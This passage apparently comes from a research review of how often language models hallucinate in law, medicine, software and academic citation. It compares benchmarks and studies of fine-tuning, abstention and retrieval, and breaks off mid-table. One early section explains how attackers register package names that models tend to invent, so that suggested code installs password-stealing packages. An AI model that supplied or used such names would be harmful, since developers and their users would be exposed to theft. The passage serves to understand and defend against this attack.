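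JavaScript's lower average may partly reflect how package names were checked. The JavaScript catalogue, NPM, had nearly 3.4 million packages in January 2025, compared with about 605,000 for Python and 170,000 for Rust. A plausible name that a model makes up is therefore more likely to match an existing package by chance in JavaScript. The name then passes the check, even if the package does something else.

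The Python rates in HALoGEN were much lower, at 0% to 7%, partly because one invented import doesn't make the whole response count as a failure. The prompts and models also differ, so the results don't contradict each other. The earlier tracing of package names to training data showed that some "invented" names are real packages under another name.

Newer models still make such mistakes when the check covers functions and arguments as well as packages. In the coding part of HalluHard, which checks all three, between 26% and 75% of responses written without web search failed.

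The security risk arises because almost anyone can register an unused name on NPM or PyPI. A developer might ask a model for code to store passwords safely and get code that imports `securehashlib`, a nonexistent package in an example from Krishna and colleagues. An attacker who asks the same model similar questions can see that it tends to suggest this name, then register it and upload a package that hashes passwords as expected but also sends them to the attacker. The next developer who follows the model's suggestion would install the package without seeing an error.

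The attack depends on the model inventing the same name repeatedly, because a name that appears once in a million answers is useless to an attacker. Llama-3-70B did repeat some of its invented imports in HALoGEN. A hallucination rate doesn't measure this repetition, because 100 different inventions and one invention repeated 100 times give the same rate.

Registration also makes hallucinations harder to measure. Once an attacker has registered the name, a check against the current catalogue will count the import as correct, even though it is now dangerous. Krishna and colleagues therefore also count a package as hallucinated if it was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff. Defenders sometimes register likely names before attackers can. One such placeholder, a Ruby package called `arangodb`, contains a message telling anyone who finds it that they failed to check ChatGPT's code.

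### Which rates can be compared

| Field | Task and study | System | Unit | Rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Research questions, Magesh and colleagues | Lexis+ AI | Answers | 17% | 2024 |
| Law | Research questions, Magesh and colleagues | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Answers | 33% | 2024 |
| Law | GDPR questions, Das and colleagues | GPT-5 with keyword search | Answers | 20.1% | 2026 |
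| Law | GDPR questions, Das and colleagues | GPT-5 with keyword search | Claims | 1.5% | 2026 |
| Law | Choosing a holding when none fits, Demir | Six generative models | Items without a correct holding | 38–86% | 2026 |
| Law | Open questions, HalluHard | GPT-5.2, thinking, no search | Claims with a citation | 33.5% | 2026 |
| Medicine | Open questions, HalluHard | GPT-5.2, thinking, no search | Claims with a citation | 74.0% | 2026 |
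| Medicine | Hospital records, Bodanki and colleagues | Epic's summary tool | Claims | 11.8% | 2026 |
| Medicine | 50 medical notes, UMass Amherst and Mendel | GPT-4o | Summaries | 42% | 2024 |
| Software | Python code, Krishna and colleagues | GPT-4o | Responses | 3.5% | 2025 |
| Software | Rust code, Krishna and colleagues | GPT-4o | Responses | 11.0% | 2025 |

The two commercial legal tools can be compared with each other because they answered the same questions under the same rules. GPT-4o's rates in Python and Rust can also be compared, with some allowance for the size of the catalogues. The two HalluHard rows are the only fair comparison between fields, though each field's rate depends on a single set of questions.

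The Westlaw rate of 33% and the GDPR rate of 20.1% are both measured per answer, but the questions, the law and the graders were different, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5 with keyword search is the better tool. The hospital summary rate of 11.8% is measured per claim, while a single Westlaw answer may contain dozens of claims, so the lower figure doesn't show that hospital summaries are safer than legal research.

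## Whether subject matter explains the differences

Hallucination rates clearly differ between domains. If the measurements were alike in everything but subject, the subject would have to be the cause. Without that condition, the rates cannot be read as a ranking of subjects, with medicine harder for models than law.

Benchmarks rarely compare domains that differ only in subject matter. The task or the way errors are counted often differs too. The domains can also differ in how well known their facts are, which is harder to notice.

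### Different tasks and different counts

Most of the nine "domains" that Ravichander and colleagues tested in HALoGEN are kinds of task, and only the software packages and scientific references come close to being subjects. GPT-4 hallucinated less in news summaries than in biographies, but both can be about the same person. The main difference between the two tasks is that the summary prompt supplies the facts. GPT-4's 86% hallucination rate on yes-or-no questions is even weaker evidence about subject matter, because all the questions in a set have the same correct answer.

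Differences between tasks can look like differences between subjects in everyday use too. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 400 real conversations with chatbots and found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 answers. The topics with the highest rates, at 60% each, were number problems and questions about dates and calendars. Both are tasks that come up in many subjects, as when a nurse asks how many days lie between two appointments.

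Which domain looks worse can depend on whether a study counts responses or individual statements. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) put 8,770 questions from five domains to 11 models. They measured both the share of responses with at least one false statement and the average share of false statements per response. For Alpaca 7B, 69% of responses about education contained a false statement, compared with 66% in the "open domain" of general knowledge. But on average, 22% of the statements in an education response were false, compared with 30% in the open domain. The questions also weren't equally hard, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose the most difficult ones for the open domain.

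These objections don't apply to HalluHard's higher rates in research and medicine than in law, because it uses the same kind of conversation and the same unit in all three fields. The verifier probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Fan and colleagues had a person check 100 of its verdicts on legal claims, and the person agreed with 86% of those on content, close to the 87.9% agreement in research.

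The fields may still differ in how familiar the model is with the necessary sources. One of the legal questions asks whether a witness may testify that the defendant had announced a plan to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. American textbooks on evidence cover that rule, so a model has probably seen the rule and its standard citations many times. Half of the research questions, however, came from little-cited papers. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured how often each field's necessary sources appear in the training data.

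### Common facts and rare ones

Models make more errors about subjects that seldom appear in their training data, as the singleton-rate bound would suggest. In an early test, Li and colleagues took the 5,000 article titles that occur most often in Wikipedia's text, sorted them into ten groups by frequency, and asked ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat to introduce about 100 from each group. Hallucination rates rose in three steps from the most frequent group to the least. The most frequent tenth of the titles accounted for over 85% of mentions and had the lowest rate. Both models are now obsolete. The sample also left out truly obscure subjects, so it may well have understated the effect.

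*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, a study of Llama-3-8B, sorted subjects into three popularity groups by Wikipedia page views. The model answered correctly for 5% of the least popular subjects and 52% of the most popular. From the least to the most popular group, errors that didn't draw on recalled knowledge fell from 94% to 34% of answers, while recall-based errors rose from 1% to 14%. A field with many well-known subjects should therefore have fewer hallucinations overall, but more that come from a wrong association.

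These are correlations, and famous subjects may be easier for other reasons. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) changed the frequencies directly. The researchers invented 100 people and gave existing models further training on sentences about them, varying only how often each person appeared with each institution. After this training, how strongly the models favored the right institution over the wrong one shifted with these frequencies. So frequency can cause such errors, at least when models learn the facts in further training.

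Hallucination rates can vary widely within one domain, such as programming. The four programming languages in HalluHard share the same task and unit of measurement. Without web search, 13 of the 15 models had their lowest rate in Python, and for another model Python tied for the lowest. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its Python responses, compared with 62.0% in Elixir and 63.3% in Scala. Fan and colleagues suggest that models hallucinate more in the less common languages because these are rarer in the training data. Python is also better documented online, so the verifier, which searches the web, may raise fewer false alarms about it.

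The effect of rarity can look like an effect of subject matter. If a model errs on 5% of common facts and 50% of rare ones in every subject, its overall error rate will be higher in subjects where more of the facts tested are rare.

| | Field with 10% rare facts | Field with 60% rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on common facts, as a share of all facts | 4.5% | 2% |
| Errors on rare facts, as a share of all facts | 5% | 30% |
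| Overall rate | 9.5% | 32% |

The second field's rate is more than three times the first's, although the subject has no effect. The model could even be slightly better in the second field and still have a higher overall rate there. If it erred on 4% of that field's common facts and 45% of its rare ones, its overall rate there would be 28.6%.

In general, if the error rates for common and rare facts are the same in both fields,

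gap between fields = difference in the share of rare facts × (error rate on rare facts − error rate on common facts)

This also limits what rarity can explain. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 33 percentage points higher in research than in law. If the model got 5% of common facts and 50% of rare facts wrong, rarity alone could produce that gap only if the share of rare facts were 73 percentage points higher in research. A smaller difference would be enough if the model's error rate on rare facts were well above 50%.

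Whether to adjust for rarity depends on why the benchmark includes rare facts. If it happens to use obscure questions in one field, the gap reflects the choice of questions. But if people working in that field ask about rare facts 60% of the time, they will face a hallucination rate of 32%. The field is then riskier for them, even though a model would do just as badly on equally rare facts in other fields.

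Rarity doesn't predict every kind of hallucination. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching phrases in medical text to numbered codes in SNOMED CT, a catalogue of clinical concepts. The researchers estimated how common each concept was from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. A concept's frequency had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how often models invented a code for it. One likely reason is that frequency in hospital notes differs from frequency in training data. For example, doctors often write "hypertension" but rarely write its code beside it.

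### Short questions in five fields

Fan and colleagues suspected that obscurity mattered more than field, so they ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science. For art and research, they wrote 50 questions each about obscure but real items and 50 each about invented ones, using the same templates for both. The obscure items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. A typical question asked for a paper's authors, its DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or the year of an artwork. Geography, history and science had 50 questions each, about facts that were either extremely obscure or made up, such as the official elevation of the nonexistent Mount Everbriar.

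Fan and colleagues found no clear dependence on field, but models hallucinated much more about obscure items than about invented ones, which the models more often declined to discuss. The researchers propose that an obscure title appears in the training data just enough for a guess to have some chance of being right, while an invented one doesn't appear at all. This fits the finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku that a familiar name can suppress the model's default refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact.

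The contrast between obscure and invented items is better evidence than the lack of a field effect, because the templates were the same. With 50 questions per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups can be about 20 points for a single model, so a moderate effect of field could easily go unnoticed. Geography, history and science also mixed obscure and invented items. If one field had more invented items than another, models would have declined to answer more often there, which could have hidden a real difference.

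### Terms that nobody has used

Invented items offer another way to compare fields, because all should be equally absent from the training data. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any that appeared in Dolma's 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. They counted any response as a hallucination unless the model abstained.

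The table gives hallucination rates for questions about the meaning of invented terms. Jung and Gonen built the medical terms from three different lists.

| Model | Medicine, MeDAL | Medicine, NCBI-disease | Medicine, UMNSRS | Science | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 38% | 8% | 27% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 69% | 24% | 54% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 23% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
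| Qwen 3 8B | 11% | 18% | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 47% | 17% | 26% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87% | 87% | 73% | 91% | 88% |

For five of the six models, the rates for science and law fall between the lowest and highest rates for medicine. Medicine would seem the safest of the three fields to a researcher who used only UMNSRS, but usually the least safe to one who used only NCBI-disease. The form of the terms may explain some of this difference. Examples from UMNSRS include single made-up words such as "Airsicol", while examples from NCBI-disease combine real medical words. Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinate more about plausible-looking terms, although the correlations were weak, at about 0.2.

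The high rates seem to conflict with the short-answer experiment, where models tended to abstain on invented items. Jung and Gonen emphasise that many of their questions presuppose that the thing exists. Averaged over the six models, the hallucination rate was 16.2% for questions about whether something existed and 33.4% for questions about what it meant. Presupposition can't explain the conflict, though, because the short-answer experiment also used questions that presuppose existence, such as who wrote an invented paper.

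The kind of detail requested explains the differences better than subject matter does. A model can assemble a definition of "hemophilia lymphoma" from its parts, but it can't work out an invented paper's DOI from the title. Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated for 41.6% of invented terms when asked for their meaning, but for only 14.1% when asked for a date. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) also found that the relation a question asks about helps predict the hallucination rate for invented subjects, even after controlling for the form of their names. This explanation is incomplete, since Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated more about the dates of invented events and other named things than about their meaning.

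The choice of models also matters. The six models in the table have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, while Fan and colleagues focused on the leading models of the time. But the Gemini result shows that small models aren't the only ones affected. Putting the same invented names into both sets of questions, with the same models and judge, would show how much each difference contributes.

Jung and Gonen also report that models treat invented concepts much like rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rates for the two had a correlation of 0.78. This is compatible with the gap that Fan and colleagues found between obscure and invented items. If every model abstained half as often on rare concepts as on invented ones, the correlation would be perfect despite the large gap. The two studies also define "rare" differently. Jung and Gonen's rare concepts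 appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, while a paper with 40 citations may appear more often than that in a model's training data.

### One task in four academic fields

The strongest evidence that the field affects hallucination rates comes from an audit of references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for important papers on about 25 topics in each of four fields. Naser then looked up the resulting 69,557 references in three scholarly databases and counted those without a close match as hallucinated.

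| Field | Hallucinated references |
|---|---|
| Natural language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

The task and the unit were the same in every field, so neither can explain the 23.5-point gap between AI and structural engineering. The number of references makes the result look more precise than it is, because references on the same topic tend to be right or wrong together. Still, a gap this large across about 25 topics per field is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

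Naser also compared the effect of field with that of the prompt's framing. Requests for "recent" papers had a hallucination rate of 74.1%, compared with 55.0% for "seminal" ones. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.193 for field and 0.115 for framing, so Naser concludes that field matters more.

That comparison is unreliable. A gap of 19 points between two groups of similar size would give a V of about 0.20, not 0.115. Both framing rates are also well above the audit's overall rate of 41.7%, which is impossible if the two groups make up the whole sample. The audit also had prompts in which models chose papers from a supplied list, and the overall rate may include them. If it does, the field rates probably include them too, and so mix recall with copying from a list.

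The matching rule is a bigger concern. When Naser accepted looser matches, the overall rate fell from 41.7% to about 17%, a drop as large as the gap between the highest and lowest fields. Most of the references that the strict rule rejected were probably real papers with faulty details. Naser reports the looser rates for each model but not for each field. If the databases cover engineering journals less completely than AI papers, more real engineering references would fail to match, which could explain part of the gap between fields.

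Naser attributes the gap to coverage in the training data. AI researchers publish much of their work openly, as preprints and blog posts, while structural engineers rely more on subscription journals. Two findings support this indirectly. All ten models did worse when asked for recent papers, which have had less time to accumulate mentions. The real papers each model named were also unusually highly cited, with a median of at least 359 citations, compared with 50 to 100 in the fields themselves. But the audit did not measure how often papers from each field appear in the training data.

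The choice of topics may matter as much as coverage. The engineering list includes narrow topics such as "post-tensioned timber connections" and "buckling restrained braces in seismic design", while the AI list includes broad ones such as "chain-of-thought reasoning in large language models". Models were instructed to name at least eight papers, but only ones they were confident existed. For a narrow topic with three or four well-known papers, a model can't easily do both. Broad engineering topics and narrow AI ones might have produced a much smaller gap.

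Studies within a single discipline suggest that hallucination rates differ a great deal between topics. Naser cites a 2025 experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depressive disorder but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. That gap is about as large as the one between AI and structural engineering, though both topics are within mental health. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science and also found substantial variation between areas.

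In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) tried to connect such differences to coverage, using citation counts as a proxy for how often a paper appears in the training data. GPT-4.1 named five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Among the 81 references to papers that existed, the similarity between the model's version and the real details correlated with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word. In a related analysis of 68 partly wrong references, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that titles and first authors were more accurate for highly cited papers, but publication years were not.

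The correlation of 0.75 excludes invented papers because they have no citation counts. It therefore shows that models reproduce famous papers more accurately, but not that they invent fewer papers on famous topics. Niimi also found that well-cited papers scored better than less-cited ones across all 100 references, but invented papers presumably counted as having no citations, which would have put them in the less-cited group automatically. Within the field of AI, results were good on image models and poor on recent techniques for language models. Coverage therefore seems to vary by topic and by paper, and a field's average hides much of that variation.

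Some researchers look for an effect of subject matter inside the models. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) finds that the neurons whose activity predicts hallucination differ between domains, and argues that the differences in behaviour therefore come from the model's internal computation rather than the test. But different prompt formats or types of answer can also activate different neurons, so this evidence has the same weakness as the benchmarks unless the tests match on those features.

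Researchers could test the coverage explanation better with fully open models, because they could count how often each paper is mentioned in the training data. They could then ask the same questions about engineering and AI papers with equal numbers of mentions. If the gap between the fields disappeared, coverage would explain it, and adding engineering papers to the training data should reduce the errors. If the gap remained, that would be much better evidence than any of the current rates that the subject itself has an effect.

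## Whether specialised training and retrieval lower the rate

If models err more in some fields because the facts there are rarer in the training data, supplying those facts should reduce the errors. Developers do this in three ways. Some continue pretraining an existing model on a field's text. Meditron, for example, is Llama 2 trained further on medical papers and clinical guidelines. Some fine-tune a model on questions and answers from the field. Both methods change the model's weights. Others leave the weights unchanged and use retrieval to add the field's documents to a general model's context, as the legal research tools do.

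### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it worse at facts it does know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in Google's PaLM 2-S, using short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first tested what the model already knew by asking each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collecting 17 answers each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

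They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions. The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of peak accuracy, after five to ten passes through the data, the models had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the models had learned all of them, and accuracy had dropped. A simple equation fits the results well:

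accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set, and accuracy is a percentage. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage was greatest when the training set held only unknown facts. After 50 passes through that set, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions about facts it had previously known best. A model trained for as long on such well-known facts answered 98.4% correctly.

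These results come from a single model that is now old, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in three models from the Qwen and Llama families in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. When they trained the smallest one on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak. Without the unknown facts, its accuracy stayed level.

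Gekhman's team had suspected that such training teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues tested another explanation, that new facts disturb stored facts about similar names. They taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. In one version the places had names such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and in the other they had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. Learning a million places with invented names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning places with codes never lowered it by more than 4.

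Both versions taught the same number of unknown facts, so a general habit of guessing or a shortage of storage space should have appeared in both. Names that were partly code had effects in between. With 10,000 new places, the loss was 2.1 points for pure codes and rose to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones.

The team's mathematical account treats the model's memory as a store in which each name is the key to an answer. Writing a new fact also shifts the answers stored under similar keys. The typical size of the disturbance to an old fact is proportional to

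*η* × √(*M* × *r*² / *d*)

where *η* is the size of each training step, *M* is the number of new facts, *r*² is the average squared similarity between the new keys and the old one, and *d* is the number of dimensions in a key. The model gets the old fact wrong once the disturbance exceeds the lead that the correct answer had over its nearest rival. This predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, but not how much.

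The experiments don't entirely rule out a guessing habit, because a model might learn to guess only when a name resembles the invented ones, which would produce much the same pattern. But the results are hard to reconcile with the simpler idea that any unknown fact encourages guessing about everything.

Kaplan's team also found a way to avoid most of the drop in accuracy on old facts. They first taught the model the question format using only known facts, then saved a frozen copy. For the rest of the training, they penalised the model when its word probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. If the aim is only to teach a format or style, developers can train just the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. A model trained this way learned 1% of the new facts and kept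 93% accuracy on the old ones.

The loss may be smaller in ordinary fine-tuning. After standard training on 15,000 general instructions and responses, the model's factual accuracy was only 2.6 points below its starting point, though it was 7.4 points below the highest level any run reached.

The effect of training on new facts also depends on whether familiar facts are mixed in. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university, to control which facts the model had already seen. When all the training examples of one kind, such as universities, concerned unfamiliar people, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a few unfamiliar examples reduced accuracy severely if they were the only ones of their kind, but much less if known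 examples remained alongside them. A company that fine-tunes a model only on its newest products would come close to this worst case.

Dang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by adding a small number of known facts late in training. In the experiments in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), however, mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented the loss.

### Teaching a model when to abstain

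Fine-tuning also affects how a model answers questions about things it never knew. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that the model learns a "blind guess", the response that would score best on average across all the unfamiliar training examples. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. When each model was given new unfamiliar questions, its answers approached the distribution of correct answers to the unfamiliar questions in its training set.

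This suggests changing the training answer to "I don't know" wherever the model lacks the fact. Kang and colleagues found that a model trained this way abstained more often as questions became less familiar. When they gave another model the same number of "I don't know" answers without matching them to unfamiliar questions, its abstentions did not depend on familiarity. A developer therefore has to find out what a particular model knows before adding refusals to its training data.

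Gekhman and colleagues tried the same remedy on a training set in which half the examples were unknown to the model. Without it, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With it, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and correct ones fell from 43 to about 36.

Kang's team also trained models by reinforcement learning under two scoring rules. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The first rule also deducted 3 points for abstaining, and the model increasingly guessed when questions were unfamiliar. The second deducted nothing for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only if the probability *p* of being right was above 60% (2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0), and the model increasingly abstained. This is a small version of the experiment that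 *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lacks.

Kaplan's explanation for forgetting doesn't contradict these results, because it concerns questions a model could answer before fine-tuning, while the blind guess concerns questions it could never answer.

### Medical models against general ones

General models often hallucinate less than specialised medical models, but many comparisons are unfair. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

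The general and medical models weren't matched for size or age. The general models included recent systems from OpenAI and Google, while medical models such as MedAlpaca-13B were small adaptations of older Llama models. The study gives a hospital good reason to prefer a leading general model to these medical ones, but it doesn't show that the medical training did any harm.

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, made the fairer comparison by pairing each of ten medical models with the general model its developers started from, so both had the same size and architecture. They also chose the best prompt for each model, because using one prompt for both can favour the medical model. An earlier paper from the project, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), compared seven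 such pairs, mostly on exam-style questions. The table shows how often the medical model did significantly better or worse when each model saw three worked examples.

| Comparison | Medical model better | No significant difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven pairs, earlier paper | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Ten pairs, questions on clinical notes | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical models beat the general ones by an average of 1.6 percentage points on tests of medical knowledge, but had no advantage on clinical notes. They may have gained so little because the general models had already trained on much of the same medical text. The extra training also relied heavily on published papers, which are very different from doctors' notes.

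These tests measured how accurately the models chose from a fixed set of answers, so the results don't show which model would invent more in a free-text reply. The general models were versions of Llama and Mistral from 2023 and 2024, and newer models might give a different result.

Fine-tuning can help a great deal when the task needs no new facts. *PVminerLLM* describes models that pick out passages from patients' messages. The researchers compared fine-tuned models with the same models given two worked examples instead. They counted a passage as hallucinated if it didn't appear word for word in the message.

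| Model | Two worked examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.16% | 1.32% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 7.03% | 1.31% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.58% | 0.88% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 1.87% | 0.73% |

After fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter model without it. Part of the gain may come from more exact copying, since a passage with even one altered comma fails the test. But the models without fine-tuning also invented whole phrases. The test doesn't measure whether the copied passage was the right one.

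### What web search changes

Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't damage the knowledge stored in them. It works very well for short questions whose answers are on the web. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on the SimpleQA benchmark for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. About 3% of the benchmark's questions or reference answers may be faulty.

The longer conversations in HalluHard are much harder. Only two models took that test both with and without search, partly because the verifier couldn't open the links that Gemini returned. These are their hallucination rates:

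| Field | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The large reductions in research and medicine are well beyond chance, but the 3.3-point increase for Opus in coding could be due to chance. Even if all 600 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points. GPT-5.2's coding rate clearly fell, by about half, so the evidence doesn't show that search makes code worse. GPT-5.2's 2.1-point increase in law could also be due to chance.

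Search almost eliminated Opus's gap between law and the other two fields with claim-based rates, research and medicine. Its hallucination rate in those two fields was about 40 points higher than in law without search, but slightly lower than in law with it. This suggests that much of the gap reflected how well the model knew the sources rather than how difficult the subject was. GPT-5.2 still had a 17-point gap between research and law with search, so access to sources can't be the whole explanation.

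On research questions, search removed most of the faulty references. The share of Opus's claims with a reference that didn't exist or had wrong details fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Many claims fail both checks, because a nonexistent paper can't support anything. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check, so subtracting the share with faulty references from the overall hallucination rate leaves the share that misreport a real paper.

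| Model, research questions | Hallucinated claims | Faulty references | Genuine reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search halved such misreporting by Opus but barely changed it for GPT-5.2, whose improvement came almost entirely from better references. A reader who checks only whether the cited papers exist would therefore greatly overestimate how much search helped.

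Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. The models couldn't open the PDFs they found, so they often cited papers without reading the full text. Claude also cited more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers. Opus may have done better partly because it chose sources that were easier to read, so its results don't necessarily show that it reads difficult ones more accurately.

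### Where retrieval fails

Retrieval takes several steps, and any of them can miss the answer. In the HalluHard verifier, for example, a language model writes a search query, receives five results, and typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. The program splits these into blocks and keeps the ones closest in meaning to the claim, about 1,500 words in total. If the evidence isn't sufficient, the model can search again, up to five times in all. The verifier could still miss the crucial sentence because the query was poor, the file wasn't opened or the block was discarded.

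Suppose a pharmacist asks a hospital's system for the maximum dose of a drug for a child with kidney disease, and the hospital's documents don't give one. The model should say so, but it may supply a dose from memory or make one up. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested this situation in August 2026 with 204 questions about figures missing from the target document. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence in 98.1% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 never invented evidence, but it ran as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable. The differences suggest that the choice of model matters when the documents lack the answer, although this is a single test by an analyst firm.

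The search may also miss a figure that exists. The system might retrieve the adult dosing guide because it shares most of its words with the question. If the model copies the adult dose correctly, the answer matches the document but is still dangerous. Fan's team classifies poor retrieval as a fault separate from hallucination. But their test only compares the claim with its source, so an adult guide cited for a child's dose would still count against the model.

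Finally, the model may have the right document and misread it, for instance by taking the dose from the wrong row of a table. It may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the document. In the medical tests, Kim and colleagues found that retrieval helped less when a model had difficulty reconciling the documents with its training.

A developer needs to know which of these failures is most common. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 80 of 100 questions and the model misreads 5% of those passages, giving 4 wrong answers. If the model also answers 60% of the other 20 questions wrongly, that adds 12, for 16 in total. Halving the misreadings would reduce the total to 14, but halving the wrong answers to the other 20 questions would reduce it to 10. In GPT-5.2's research answers, most failures involve a real paper that doesn't support the claim, so the priorities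 there are different.

### Which errors each approach can reach

Training on new facts can supply what a model lacks (Type C errors), but it is slow and can disrupt what the model has learned about similar names. Training on facts that the model already recalls some of the time is more promising for recall errors (Type A). Gekhman and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on such facts correctly answered 69.9% of questions about other facts of this kind, compared with 60.1% for a model fine-tuned only on the facts it recalled most reliably. The two models did equally well on questions about the most reliably recalled facts.

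| Approach | Errors it can reduce | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Training on new facts | Errors about facts missing from the original data | Errors about similar facts the model used to know |
| Training on partly known facts | Failures to recall what the model has learned | Few in these experiments |
| Training to say "I don't know" | Guesses about unfamiliar subjects | No false statements, but some refusals where the model had the answer |
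| Retrieval | Errors about rare, missing or recent facts, and invented references | Errors copied from unsuitable documents, and false claims attached to real sources |

Falsehoods that are common in a field (Type B errors) are harder to correct. Fine-tuning on accurate examples may override a myth the model has learned, but none of these experiments tested that. Retrieval can correct the myth if the model finds and follows a reliable source. On the open web, however, the model may find the same pages it learned the myth from and cite them as evidence.

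## Testing and deploying a model in one domain

A clinic that wants a model to answer staff questions needs to know how often the model will get those questions wrong. Published hallucination rates come from other questions and often from other tasks. A high general ranking doesn't guarantee good performance on a particular organisation's tasks either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own general index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

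### The field's own questions

A model's overall error rate depends on its rate for each type of question and on how often each type comes up:

overall rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *w* is a type's share of all questions and *r* is the model's error rate on that type. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two models, with these made-up figures:

| Type of question | Share in a general test | Share at the clinic | Model A wrong | Model B wrong |
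|---|---|---|---|---|
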